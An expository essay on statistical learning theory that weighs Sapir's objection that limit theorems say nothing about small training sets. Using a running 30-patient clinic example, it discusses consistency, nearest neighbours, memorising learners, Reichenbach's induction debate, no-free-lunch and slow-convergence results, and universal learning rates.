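# Learning theory's growing training set, and learning from small, unrepresentative samples

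## Learning from examples, and the objection that no training set grows without end

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will also work on new cases. It began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely known in the 1990s through the support vector machine, a classification method that grew out of it (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). Many of its best-known results describe what a learning method does as the number of examples grows without end, but anyone who trains a model has a fixed number of examples, often a small one. Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, concludes from this mismatch that the theory does not describe machine learning as practitioners know it.

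### Thirty patients, two measurements, one diagnosis

Suppose a clinic has the records of 30 patients. Each record holds two measurements, say a blood marker and a blood pressure, and a diagnosis of ill or healthy. The clinic wants a rule that takes a new patient's two measurements and returns a diagnosis. This is called supervised learning because each example comes with an answer that someone believed to be right. The 30 records are the training set, or sample, of size n = 30. A rule from measurements to diagnosis is a predictor, and a procedure that turns a training set into a predictor is a learner.

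Theorists assume that the records come from an unknown distribution, which fixes how often each combination of measurements and diagnosis occurs among the patients the clinic might see. They put no restriction on its form, so the measurements need not determine the diagnosis. Two patients with identical measurements may have different diagnoses, because a doctor made an error or because ill and healthy people can have the same values on both measurements. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate the second case with the task of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then any guess at that height will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

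The standard theory does require the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example is a separate draw from the same source, and that new cases come from that source too. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this assumption is safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists pick the compounds they test. The clinic's 30 patients meet the assumption if they resemble a random draw from its future patients, but not if, for instance, the clinic kept only the records of severe cases.

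The true risk of a predictor f is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y), where X is the measurements and Y is the diagnosis. Its empirical risk is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, Rₙ(f) = (mistakes on the n examples)/n. A rule that misdiagnoses 3 of the 30 patients has an empirical risk of 10%. Its true risk might be 8% or 35%, and nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution. The Bayes risk is the lowest true risk that any predictor can reach on a given distribution. A predictor reaches it by returning, for each pair of readings, whichever diagnosis is more common among people with those readings. If the groups overlap, the Bayes risk is above zero, and no amount of data will lower it.

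A learner picks its predictor from a set called the hypothesis class. For the clinic, this could be all the straight lines that divide a chart of the two measurements into an "ill" side and a "healthy" side. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk, here the line that misplaces the fewest of the 30 patients. If the real boundary is strongly curved, even the best line will do poorly. A much richer class, with curves that can wind around every patient, leads to overfitting, where a curve fits all 30 records perfectly, including accidents and recording errors, but does badly on the thirty-first patient.

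The last term, the learning curve, is a plot of a learner's average true risk against the sample size n. For n = 30, the average is taken over many clinics that each draw their own 30 patients from the same source and train the same learner. Repeating this with 60 patients, then 120, gives further points on the curve. Limit results describe the curve as n grows without end, but the clinic needs to know its height at 30.

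### The law of large numbers, and the predictor it leaves out

ERM looks like common sense, and a famous theorem seems to stand behind it. Take one fixed rule, such as "ill if the blood marker exceeds 5", which the clinic found in a textbook before it looked at its own records. On each patient the rule is either right or wrong, so its results on the 30 patients behave like 30 tosses of one biased coin. By the law of large numbers, the average of such tosses approaches its expected value as the tosses accumulate. For the fixed rule this means Rₙ(f) → R(f): choose any margin, however small, and the probability that empirical and true risk differ by more than that margin tends to zero as n grows. (Inequalities that attach a number to this probability at a given n also exist.)

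But the clinic wants to choose a rule by looking at the records, not grade one from a textbook, and the argument about coin tosses does not cover a rule chosen that way. Suppose the clinic tries 1,000 worthless rules on the 30 patients. Each rule in effect diagnoses by tossing a fair coin, so its true risk is 50%. The chance that at least one gets 23 or more diagnoses right is above 90%. ERM would then select the best scorer and report an empirical risk of about 23% or less. The law of large numbers still holds for each rule on its own, but ERM picks the rule that happens to do best on this sample, so that rule's empirical risk tends to understate its true risk.

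With 1,000 rules, more patients would fix this, since the law of large numbers holds for any finite number of fixed predictors at once. With infinitely many, it can fail. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example with a single measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the label is +1 from one half upwards and −1 below. Their predictor memorises the training set, returning the stored label for any value in it and +1 for everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training set, so it minimises empirical risk. On new cases it is wrong half the time, however large the training set is, even though the Bayes risk is zero. More data alone is therefore not enough to make ERM work. The hypothesis class has to be restricted so that empirical risk converges to true risk for all its members simultaneously, and much of the theory is about which restrictions achieve that.

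### Sapir's objection

Marina Sapir has pressed the case against this theory in several papers since 2018. The argument rests on four premises, of unequal strength.

The objection starts from the conditions practitioners work under. *Learnable* (Sapir, 2018) describes a company that gives its data scientists whatever records it has, the highest error rate it will accept, and a deadline. More records may not exist, because there are only so many patients or engines of the relevant kind, and collecting more is expensive. *Logic of Machine Learning* (Sapir, 2020) adds that decisions cannot wait, so "data shortage is not a bug, it is a feature". On this premise, real learning uses one finite training set gathered by a deadline.

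A toy problem in the 2018 paper shows how hard that situation can be. There are 50 possible cases, and the training set contains each of them exactly once. Every case has a usual label, which turns up 90% of the time. The company will accept an error rate of up to 12%, and a predictor that gives each case its usual label would have an error rate of 10%. But the learner cannot tell which of the 50 recorded labels are unusual, so it can do no better than copy them all. Sapir puts its chance of success at 77%, by requiring that at most 12% of the recorded labels be unusual. The true chance is far lower, because future labels vary too. With k unusual labels in the training set, the error rate is 10% + 80% × k/50, which stays within 12% only if k is 0 or 1. The chance of that is about 3%, so a learner with this one sample will almost certainly fail to find an acceptable predictor, even though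 one exists.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that no training set grows without end. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf themselves remark that in reality a learner sees only finitely many points. A clinic may add patients and retrain its model next year, but each time it will train on a finite set.

Sapir (2022), in *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data*, claims that theorists justify learners by how those learners behave as the training set grows. According to Sapir, the whole theory assumes, without saying so, that the distribution is fixed and that the training set can grow until it represents that distribution well. Sapir's main evidence is a sentence from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, who find it reasonable to ask that a learner given more and more examples should eventually converge to an optimal solution. Sapir replies that nothing about this request is intuitive, "because training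 set is fixed".

The quotation is accurate, but von Luxburg and Schölkopf use it to introduce one concept, consistency, which is by definition about the limit. Later in the same article they turn to bounds for finitely many examples. The premise is therefore right about consistency but too sweeping as a description of the whole theory. Sapir's own complaints reflect this. In the 2018 paper, Sapir applies a textbook formula for the number of examples that suffices for a given accuracy and finds that even a small hypothesis class calls for 140,672 of them, while a popular data set on heart disease has 303 records. That comparison may be damaging, though a number that suffices need not be necessary. But complaining that the theory's numbers are too large presupposes that it gives bounds for finite samples.

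Sapir then argues that the results cannot be useful because their assumptions are not satisfied. As stated, this misdescribes the theorems. A consistency theorem does not assume that anyone's training set grows. It assumes i.i.d. examples and certain properties of the learner, and its conclusion is about a whole sequence of training sets, of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. A clinic can have only 30 patients without violating these assumptions. The argument is harder to dismiss when restated as the claim that a theorem that gives no information about any particular finite n cannot justify trusting a learner at n = 30.

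As evidence, Sapir adds that practitioners reject ERM because it overfits. This counts for little against the theory, because the theory's own example of the memorising predictor shows that ERM over an unrestricted class overfits.

Sapir argues that the remaining premise, a training set that grows without end, rules out several questions that trouble practitioners. If the training set eventually mirrors the distribution, it cannot be unrepresentative, and any surplus of odd cases will be evened out, so outliers are not a concern. Nor can one ask which learner copes better with the quirks of a small sample, because any two learners that converge to the solution are equally good, whatever they do at n = 30.

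Much of this is correct when a sample is unrepresentative by chance. If 5 of the clinic's 30 patients have a rare condition that affects 1 person in 100, more data will dilute them, but a theorem about the limit leaves out the damage they do in the meantime. Systematic faults persist as the data grows. A laboratory that mislabels one record in ten will still mislabel one in ten when it has a million, and a clinic that sees only severe cases will collect a million severe cases. Such problems can be studied in the limit, provided one drops the assumption that all examples come from the distribution of interest.

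Sapir similarly claims that testing a predictor on data kept apart from the training set makes no sense in the theory, partly because the theory assumes that measurements determine the diagnosis exactly. Sapir is wrong about the theory's assumption, because the standard setting allows the same measurements to go with different diagnoses, as does Sapir's own formal statement of the problem in 2018.

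In the 2020 paper, Sapir also objects to guarantees that hold "with 95% probability". Such a guarantee refers to all the training sets the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic drew only one. Sapir calls the others "pure speculation", so a low failure rate among them implies nothing about the set the clinic has. If this is right, it counts against guarantees at a fixed n as much as those about limits. It also counts against the error rate of a medical test, which describes many patients and not any one of them. Most people still prefer the test with the lower error rate, and a defender of the theory would likewise prefer the learner with the lower failure rate.

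In place of the statistical account Sapir proposes a logical one, in which a learner looks for the hypothesis least inconsistent with the observations.

### Vapnik's question, and the rest of the answer

Vladimir Vapnik (2000), one of the founders of the theory, opens the chapter on consistency in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* by asking why anyone needs an asymptotic theory, which describes what happens as the number of observations grows without end, if the goal is to build algorithms that learn from a limited number of them. Sapir quotes Vapnik's reply in three of the papers, each time in the same shortened form: to construct any theory, one has to use some concepts in terms of which to develop it. Sapir takes this to mean that statisticians had laws of large numbers to work with, so the problem had to become one about ever larger training sets.

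In his reply, Vapnik also says that it is extremely important to use concepts that describe necessary and sufficient conditions for consistency, because this guarantees that the theory is general and "cannot be improved from the conceptual point of view". In the same chapter he introduces a measure of how varied a hypothesis class is, and in the next he uses it to derive quantitative results on the rate of learning, from which one can construct algorithms.

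In the clinic example, some property of the hypothesis class decides whether ERM can be trusted. It might be the number of predictors in the class, the number of adjustable parameters, or the number of different ways the class can split a set of patients into ill and healthy. A condition that is merely sufficient might exclude classes from which one could in fact learn, while one that is merely necessary might admit classes that fail. A condition that is both admits exactly the classes that work, and Vapnik could find such a condition in the limit. On this account, one studies the limit to identify the right quantity, then uses that quantity in statements about finite samples. In line with this, the preface describes one later chapter as giving a "nonasymptotic theory" of bounds and another as giving a theory of small sample sizes.

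The shortened quotation therefore leaves out the part that answers the question, but even the full answer may not be sufficient. A concept that makes the right distinction in the limit may not be the most informative one at n = 30, where a quite different feature of the data may matter more. Only calculation can show whether the resulting bounds are tight enough to help a clinic.

Vapnik did not value limit results for their own sake. The book discusses a family of methods from the 1960s for estimating a whole distribution without assuming its form. Statisticians had proved that these methods converge for a very wide range of distributions, and at the best possible rate for smooth ones. But in experiments they did little better than older techniques, and Vapnik infers that with limited observations the methods "do not possess their remarkable asymptotic properties". Vapnik concluded that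 anyone working with little information should avoid solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. A clinic that needs a diagnosis, for example, should look for the boundary directly and not first estimate how every combination of readings is distributed. Vapnik and Sapir are closer on the gap between limit results and small samples than the truncated quotation suggests.

### The limit as a model of a finite sample

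Statisticians outside learning theory defend limits as approximations, a defence that does not depend on any later chapter about finite samples. *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* (Clifton, 2019) describes an asymptotic framework as a model of what happens in finite samples. Like any scientific model, it keeps the features that (one hopes) matter and discards the rest. The central limit theorem, the standard example, keeps the fact that averages of many observations closely follow a bell curve, and drops the complicated terms that are present at every finite n and fade as n grows. Physicists simplify in the same way when they ignore air resistance or treat a surface as frictionless, and on this view the fact that no sample is infinite is no stronger an objection.

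A limit can be a bad model of finite data. Clifton mentions estimators that look better than the best possible in the standard limit but are known to perform poorly on finite data. A different limit, in which the true value shifts as n grows so that hard cases stay hard, describes them more realistically. The clinic example involves a similar choice. We can let the number of patients grow while the number of measurements stays at two, or let both grow together. The second limit is the better guide for someone with 30 patients and 500 measurements.

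The reply to the defence, which its defenders accept, is that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n", where n is the sample size. Geyer (2012) quotes this line from the statistician Lucien Le Cam in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, and illustrates it with an estimator that equals 42 until the sample reaches ten billion and follows a respectable method from then on. No one would use this estimator, but in the limit it is exactly as good as the respectable method, so the usual theory of the limit does not distinguish them.

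An estimator like that is contrived, but methods that people use can also behave differently in the limit than on any finite sample. AdaBoost, a popular learner, adds up many simple classifiers, one per round, each with its own weight. *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (Belanich and Ortiz, 2015) reproduces lecture slides in which the statistician Leo Breiman reported a proof that an infinite-data version of the method reaches the Bayes risk. The proof required the squares of all the weights to have a finite sum. With n examples, however, every weight is at least 2/n, so the sum grows without bound as the rounds continue. This happens with 30 patients, where every weight is at least 1/15, and more slowly with 30 million. Breiman called this an essential difference between the finite and infinite cases, however large the sample, and noted that on most data sets he had tried,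 the method did not settle down as the infinite version does. He was "not a fan of endless asymptotics", but still thought it necessary to know whether a predictor is consistent.

Geyer argues that only a check on the case at hand justifies relying on a limit. One fits a model to the data, uses a computer to draw many artificial data sets of the same size from that model, and sees whether the limit theorem describes them well. In an example from animal breeding with 500 related individuals, the approximation was slightly off, and the simulation supplied a correction. With 2,000 individuals, the problem disappeared. Geyer concludes that asymptotics is "only a heuristic", though often a very good one.

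This check is harder in learning theory, which assumes no particular form for the distribution and so provides no fitted model to draw from. The clinic could draw artificial data sets from its own 30 records, but Geyer warns that such resampling works only when the sample already resembles its source, that is, when n is very large. The clinic could instead assume a form for the distribution of its patients, but the answer would be only as reliable as that assumption. It could also set aside some of the 30 patients and test the rule on them. This would give a rough estimate of the rule's error without relying on a limit, but would leave fewer patients to learn from.

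## Consistency: a guarantee about the limit

A learner is consistent if its true risk approaches the best attainable value as the training set grows. Breiman thought it necessary to know whether a predictor is consistent, but Sapir thinks practitioners have no use for the answer. How much consistency guarantees about any one training set depends on whether the definition fixes the sample size before or after the distribution.

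### Three definitions and the order of the quantifiers

Write fₙ for the predictor that a learner returns after n examples. Its true risk R(fₙ) depends on the luck of the draw, since a second clinic with 30 other patients would arrive at a different rule. Any claim about convergence therefore has to allow for unlucky samples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call a learner consistent for a distribution D, within a hypothesis class F, if for every margin ε > 0

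P(R(fₙ) − R(f_F) > ε) → 0 as n → ∞,

where f_F is the member of F with the lowest true risk. The learner is Bayes-consistent for D if the same holds with the Bayes risk, R*, in place of R(f_F).

Suppose the clinic's best straight line misdiagnoses 12% of patients and the Bayes risk is 5%. ERM over straight lines is consistent within its class, so with more patients its true risk approaches 12%. The seven-point gap between 12% and the Bayes risk is the approximation error, which comes from considering only lines. More patients reduce only the estimation error, which is the gap in true risk between the line the clinic chose and the best line.

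Both definitions concern a single distribution, and the clinic does not know which distribution it faces. A learner is universally consistent if it is consistent for every distribution. Without further qualification, the term means consistency with respect to the Bayes risk. *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) defines it using the average true risk over training sets, which is the height of the learning curve. For error rates, which lie between 0 and 1, the two versions are equivalent.

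Universal consistency means that for every distribution D, every margin ε and every failure rate δ, there is a number N such that for all n ≥ N, R(fₙ) ≤ R* + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Because N is chosen after D, it may be different for each distribution. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) makes this explicit by defining N as a function with the distribution among its inputs. The clinic cannot evaluate that function because it does not know its distribution.

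A more useful guarantee would fix N before the distribution, so that the same N worked for every distribution. No learner can meet that guarantee if there are infinitely many possible cases. Suppose n = 30 and there are 30,000 equally likely cases, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin toss. The learner has seen at most 30 of them. On the others its answers are right half the time on average, whatever its method, so its average error over all possible labellings is at least 49.95%. For at least one labelling, its error must be at least that high, even though the Bayes risk is zero. The same construction works for any n, with 1,000n cases in place of 30,000.

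This is a version of what theorists call the no-free-lunch theorem, and it does not contradict universal consistency. The theorem fixes the sample size and then finds a bad distribution, whereas consistency fixes the distribution and then finds a large enough sample. (PAC learning, a stronger notion, does put N first, but it compares the learner only with the best member of a restricted class.)

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that consistency puts no upper limit on the error of the rule the clinic has just learned. They add that if a consistent learner does badly, the clinic cannot tell whether it considered the wrong kind of rule or had too few patients. Even if it knew that it had too few patients, it would not know how many more it needed.

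### Why nearest neighbours converges

Nobody knew whether any learner was universally consistent until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that one of the simplest methods in use, k-nearest neighbours, can be. To diagnose a new patient, this method finds the k patients in the training set with the most similar measurements and returns their majority diagnosis.

The method is not consistent when k = 1. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, adapted here to the clinic, every patient has a 90% chance of being ill whatever the measurements. The best rule is to always answer "ill", which gives a Bayes risk of 10%. The nearest neighbour is ill 90% of the time, and copying its diagnosis is then wrong for 10% of new patients. When the neighbour is healthy, copying is wrong for 90% of them. The total error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Training on a million patients would not lower it, because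 a closer neighbour is just as likely to have the unusual diagnosis.

Voting among three neighbours reduces the error to 12.2%, because the unusual diagnosis wins the vote only 2.8% of the time. With five neighbours the error is 10.7%. But for any fixed k, a little of the excess over the Bayes risk remains. Cesa-Bianchi shows that for odd k, the average true risk in the limit is at most R* + 2√(R*/k). The excess is sure to vanish only if the Bayes risk R* is zero or k increases with n.

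But k must not increase too fast. If k = n, every new patient simply gets the most common diagnosis in the whole training set. Stone's second condition, that k/n tends to zero, keeps the neighbours close. If one patient in 1,000 falls inside a small circle around the new patient's measurements, then about n/1,000 of the n training patients will be inside it. Once k is smaller than that number, all k nearest neighbours lie inside the circle. Since k/n tends to zero, this eventually happens for every circle, however small, that a patient has a nonzero probability of falling inside.

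When both conditions hold, the vote is eventually among many patients who are all nearly identical to the new one. If the proportion of ill people changes little over short distances, the law of large numbers brings the proportion among the neighbours close to the true proportion at that point, and the majority picks the more likely answer. The vote can still pick the less likely answer where the true proportion is near one half, but this raises the error only slightly. If 51% of such patients are ill, answering "healthy" raises the error from 49% to 51%.

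The harder part of the proof removes the assumption about short distances. Even a proportion that changes abruptly can be closely approximated by a smooth one for all but a small fraction of patients. Those exceptions cannot distort many votes, because geometry limits how many people can have the same stored patient among their k nearest. The result therefore holds for every distribution over a fixed number of numerical measurements.

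Stone's theorem does not determine which k the clinic should use. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions, and so does setting it to the natural logarithm of n. For 30 patients, the first choice gives about 5 neighbours and the second about 3.

### A learner that only memorises

Nearest neighbours is a sensible method, so its consistency is unsurprising once one has seen the argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also consider a learner called Memorize, a version of the memorising predictor used to show how ERM can fail. Memorize returns the most common stored label for a case it has seen, and a fixed label, say 0, for any other case. It never uses one case to draw a conclusion about another.

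Memorize is nevertheless universally consistent if the possible cases are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. List them from most to least probable. Their probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε there is a finite M such that the first M cases account for all but ε of the total. Let p be the probability of the rarest of these M cases. The chance that a particular one is still missing after n examples is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below e^(−pn), so the chance that any of them is missing is below M·e^(−pn). This tends to zero as n grows. A large enough training set therefore almost certainly contains each of the M cases, and contains it often enough for the majority label to be right. The remaining cases have a combined probability of at most ε.

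Suppose the clinic rounds the blood marker to one of 100 values and blood pressure to one of 200, which makes 20,000 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, a new patient matches one of the 30 stored patients at most 0.15% of the time. Memorize would need about 60,000 stored patients to cover 95% of the pairs. On a finer scale, the number of patients needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but Memorize is still consistent.

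The argument fails at its first step when values are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Each value has probability zero, so any finite list of values also has probability zero. New cases therefore never match old ones, and Memorize always returns its default for them. This is why von Luxburg and Schölkopf's memorising predictor was wrong half the time at every sample size.

Memorize fails on the interval, but a computer stores each measurement with a finite number of digits. Two ordinary 64-bit numbers can take at most 2¹²⁸ pairs of values, about 3 × 10³⁸, and Memorize is consistent on any finite set of cases. The definition therefore does not distinguish Memorize from nearest neighbours for data on an actual computer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that the example "raises doubt about the usefulness of consistency guarantees".

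### A learner that waits for a billion examples

A learner can be universally consistent even if, unlike Memorize, it ignores its data until the training set is enormous. Suppose a learner answers "healthy" for everyone until the training set reaches a billion patients, and from then on runs k-nearest neighbours with a suitable k. If nearest neighbours needs N examples for some distribution, margin and failure rate, this delayed learner needs the larger of N and a billion. It is still universally consistent, because the definition requires only that some such number exist. Geyer's estimator, which equals 42 up to a sample size of ten billion, is consistent for the same reason.

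The number a billion and the answer "healthy" are arbitrary choices. Any learner can be run up to any sample size and then replaced by a consistent learner, and the combination will be consistent. Conversely, a clinic could run nearest neighbours up to a trillion patients, more people than have ever lived, and answer "healthy" after that. This learner is inconsistent, but no clinic would ever see enough patients to notice. Whether a learner is consistent therefore implies nothing, by itself, about its behaviour at n = 30 or any other finite size.

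Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a less contrived way to combine a learner with Memorize. The procedure runs any learner and computes an upper bound on the true risk of its predictor. It keeps the predictor if the bound is small enough and uses Memorize otherwise. When the set of cases is countable, this makes a very wide range of learners universally consistent, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David see little reason to prefer one learner to another for its consistency.

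An inconsistent learner may even be the better choice when the sample is small. Cesa-Bianchi sketches two learning curves that cross. The inconsistent learner's risk starts lower but levels off above the Bayes risk, while the consistent learner's risk starts higher and falls below the other only after some sample size m*. Suppose the best possible line for a clinic's data has an error of 12%. The line learned from 30 patients might have an error of 14%, while nearest neighbours is still at 20%. If the curves cross at 5,000 patients and the clinic will never have more than 200, it should use the line.

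### The long run in philosophy

Philosophers had much the same argument about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had argued that past regularities cannot prove that they will continue. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction without such a proof. Suppose we want to know what proportion of an endless sequence of patients is ill. Reichenbach's rule, often called the straight rule, is to estimate that proportion by the proportion observed so far. If the observed proportion tends to a limit, then by the definition of a limit the estimates will eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there. If it has no limit, no rule can find one, so we lose nothing by following the straight rule.

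In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) applies the same form of reasoning to machine learning and calls it "optimist's decision theory". Hanneke drops the i.i.d. assumption and looks for a learner that succeeds on every data source where any learner could. Such a rule is easy to find for Reichenbach's problem, but no single learner can do this for prediction if it must fix its predictor after n labelled examples. Hanneke constructs one that can if it may keep revising its predictor as new unlabelled cases arrive. Hanneke also argues that no test on the data can reliably establish whether a source allows learning, so the optimist has to assume that it does.

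In the 1950s, Wesley Salmon pressed the best-known objection to Reichenbach, that infinitely many rules can be defended in the same way as the straight rule. If 12 of the clinic's 30 patients are ill, the straight rule estimates 40%. Another rule adds 15/n to the observed proportion, where n is the number of patients. It estimates 90% from the same 30 patients, but with 15,000 patients the addition is only a tenth of a percentage point, and it approaches zero as n grows. Other corrections that vanish in the limit can produce any estimate from 30 patients. Reichenbach knew of these rivals and preferred the straight rule for its simplicity. Salmon objected that rules that give different estimates from the same evidence differ in more than convenience.

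Salmon tried to exclude the rival rules by adding two requirements. The estimates for "ill" and "healthy" must add up to 100%, which excludes the 15/n rule, and they must not depend on the vocabulary used to describe the patients. These requirements are reasonable, but they still allow a rule that bases its estimates on the first patient alone until it has data on a billion patients, and then switches to the straight rule.

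Formal learning theory offers a more systematic reply by judging methods of inquiry on whether they reliably reach the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates this with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far has been green. Either all emeralds are green, or they are "grue(t)", which means green before the t-th observation and blue from then on. The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then switch to the matching grue hypothesis. This rule eventually settles on the truth in every case. A rule that always predicts that the next emerald will be blue fails if all emeralds are green, because it never conjectures that they are. Requiring long-run reliability therefore excludes some methods, although someone using a reliable method may not know when it has reached the truth.

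Consistency does not exclude enough rules, however. According to the encyclopedia, a rule that conjectures grue(3) until it has seen three green emeralds, and "all green" after that, is just as reliable as the natural rule. Strevens, a philosopher of science, complains that learning theorists have a "devil-may-care attitude" to what their methods recommend in the short term, where "short term" means any finite period.

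The reply is to ask for more than eventual truth. One further aim is to change one's mind as rarely as possible. The natural rule changes its conjecture at most once, while the rule that begins with grue(3) may have to change twice if the emeralds are green for a while and then blue. Another aim is to reach the truth quickly. A rule that makes no conjecture until it has seen a billion emeralds never changes its mind more often than the natural rule, but it reaches the truth later if all emeralds are green, and never sooner. With both aims, the theory does favour one conjecture after a single emerald.

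This works because the emerald problem has no noise, and the first blue emerald refutes every hypothesis but one. In the clinic, a learner's estimates shift with almost every new patient, so there is no final change of mind to count. The delayed learner also isn't always slower. If most patients are healthy at every combination of readings, answering "healthy" is optimal from the first patient, and nearest neighbours will sometimes do worse. To justify preferring nearest neighbours at n = 30, the clinic needs either an assumption about its patients or a guarantee that holds at that sample size.

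Recent work on when induction is possible has the same limitation. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, studies learners that predict labels one at a time, and distinguishes three guarantees by what the bound on mistakes may depend on. The bound may be the same for the whole hypothesis class, vary with the true hypothesis, or vary with both the true hypothesis and the sequence of observations. Lu calls the third guarantee, consistency, weak and less informative, since the bound is known only after the fact. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, proves that a class allows consistency if and only if finite sets of observations can be ranked so that every mistake moves the learner down the ranking, and no true hypothesis lets the learner move down forever. Even then, a learner that deliberately errs a billion times before following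 the successful method still meets the guarantee, because it makes only finitely many mistakes.

### Consistency as a minimum test

Defenders of consistency usually call it a minimum requirement for a learner. A learner that is not universally consistent will keep making avoidable errors on some distribution, however much data it gets. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe consistency as a worst-case statement that an algorithm makes no systematic errors in the end.

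Testing an algorithm for consistency can expose real flaws. Cesa-Bianchi examines a common way of growing a decision tree, which classifies cases by a series of cuts such as "blood marker above 5". At each step the algorithm makes the single cut that lowers the error most. Suppose that 98% of patients belong to a group in which people are ill if two measurements are both high or both low, and healthy otherwise. A few cuts together would separate the ill from the healthy perfectly, but no single cut helps, because each side still contains equal numbers of both. Among the other 2%, illness alternates in bands, and one more cut always helps a little. The algorithm therefore uses every cut on the 2%, and its error never falls below 49%, although the Bayes risk is zero. A shortage of data cannot be the cause, because Cesa-Bianchi gives the algorithm the true reduction in error at each step.

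Sterkenburg (2026) is more reserved in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. He agrees with Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that consistency is so weak that unreasonable learners satisfy it, but leaves open whether it can still serve as a "sanity check", necessary but not sufficient for justifying a learner. The paper defends a rule that trades off fit to the data against the complexity of the hypothesis class. That rule can be universally consistent, but Sterkenburg bases the case for it on bounds that hold at a given sample size.

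Consistency doesn't even seem necessary for a clinic with 30 patients. ERM over straight lines is inconsistent because some boundaries are curved, but it may still be the best choice available. The clinic could formally fix the inconsistency by promising to consider curves once it has 10,000 patients, but that wouldn't change the line it draws today. The reason a method is inconsistent is more informative than the fact that it is. A single nearest neighbour is inconsistent because it copies one patient's diagnosis, which may be unusual. In the example where 90% of patients are ill, this adds eight percentage points to the expected error, whether n is 30 or a million. The straight line is inconsistent only because its shape is limited, and with so few patients that limit may protect it from overfitting.

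## How fast and how steadily error falls as examples are added

A consistent learner may need 100 patients or 100 billion to come close to the Bayes risk. With a rate that held for every distribution, the clinic could work out how many patients it needs, but no learner has such a rate. For example, if a learner's average error after n patients exceeded the Bayes risk by at most 1/n on every distribution, 30 patients would bring the clinic within about three percentage points of the best possible rule. Weaker kinds of rate exist, but they contain constants that the clinic cannot know.

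### No rate holds for every distribution

In 1982 Luc Devroye proved that convergence to the Bayes risk can be arbitrarily slow. As Devroye and Lugosi (1995) restate the result, for any learner and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that tends to zero, there is one fixed distribution on which the learner's average error after n examples exceeds the Bayes risk by at least aₙ (or is at least 50%, if that is lower) for infinitely many n. A later version covers every n, provided the sequence never rises and starts no higher than 1/16. Suppose the sequence stays at 6% up to a million patients and at 5% up to a trillion, then falls to zero. Whatever learner the clinic uses, there is a distribution with a Bayes risk of zero on which its average error is still at least 5% after a trillion patients.

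This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem because a single distribution is bad at every sample size, even for a universally consistent learner. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the bad distribution may change with the sample size.

The proof again fixes labels by tossing coins, but this time the cases have unequal probabilities and are numbered from most to least probable. After n examples the learner has seen at most n different cases, so the unseen cases are together at least as probable as all those after the n-th. The learner is wrong on unseen cases half the time on average. However slowly aₙ falls, the probabilities can be chosen so that those of the cases after the n-th always add up to at least 8aₙ. The error, averaged over all labellings, is then at least 4aₙ.

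The last step is to find one labelling that is bad at every n. If the remaining probability is divided among many rare cases, the learner's share of wrong guesses on them will rarely be far below half, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely comes up mostly heads. With suitable probabilities, the chance that the error is below 2aₙ is at most e^(−2n). Over all n, these chances add up to less than 16%. So for at least one labelling, there is at least an 84% chance that the error is 2aₙ or more at every n, which makes the average error larger than aₙ at every n.

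The speed of learning thus depends on how much probability lies in rare cases. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, studies a simple learner that, much like Memorize, can handle only cases it has already seen. With 100 equally likely cases, the chance that a new case is missing from a training set of n examples is 0.99ⁿ, which is 74% for 30 examples, 5% for 300 and less than one in a trillion for 3,000. If the k-th most common case instead has a probability proportional to 1/k², the chance is lower for 30 examples, at about 12%, but it falls only roughly as 1/√n, to 4% for 300 and 1.3% for 3,000.

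Knowing how the measurements are distributed would not be enough to give the clinic a rate, because the theorem holds even for a single measurement spread evenly between 0 and 1. To get a rate, the clinic would have to assume something about how the diagnosis depends on the measurements.

### Three rates, and the constants they leave open

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, make that assumption through the hypothesis class. They suppose that it contains predictors with a true risk of zero, or as close to zero as one likes. A class is learnable at rate R if some learner has the following property: for every distribution that fits the assumption, there are positive constants C and c such that

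average true risk after n examples ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

Apart from a few trivial classes, every class has one of three optimal rates: the error falls exponentially (R(n) = e^(−n)), linearly (R(n) = 1/n), or can fall arbitrarily slowly. No class has an optimal rate of 1/√n or 1/n², for example.

Any finite class has the exponential rate. Suppose the clinic has a list of 1,000 rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all its records. Let ε be the smallest error among the imperfect rules. A given imperfect rule fits all n records with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any imperfect rule fits them all is at most 1,000 × (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same bound applies to the average error.

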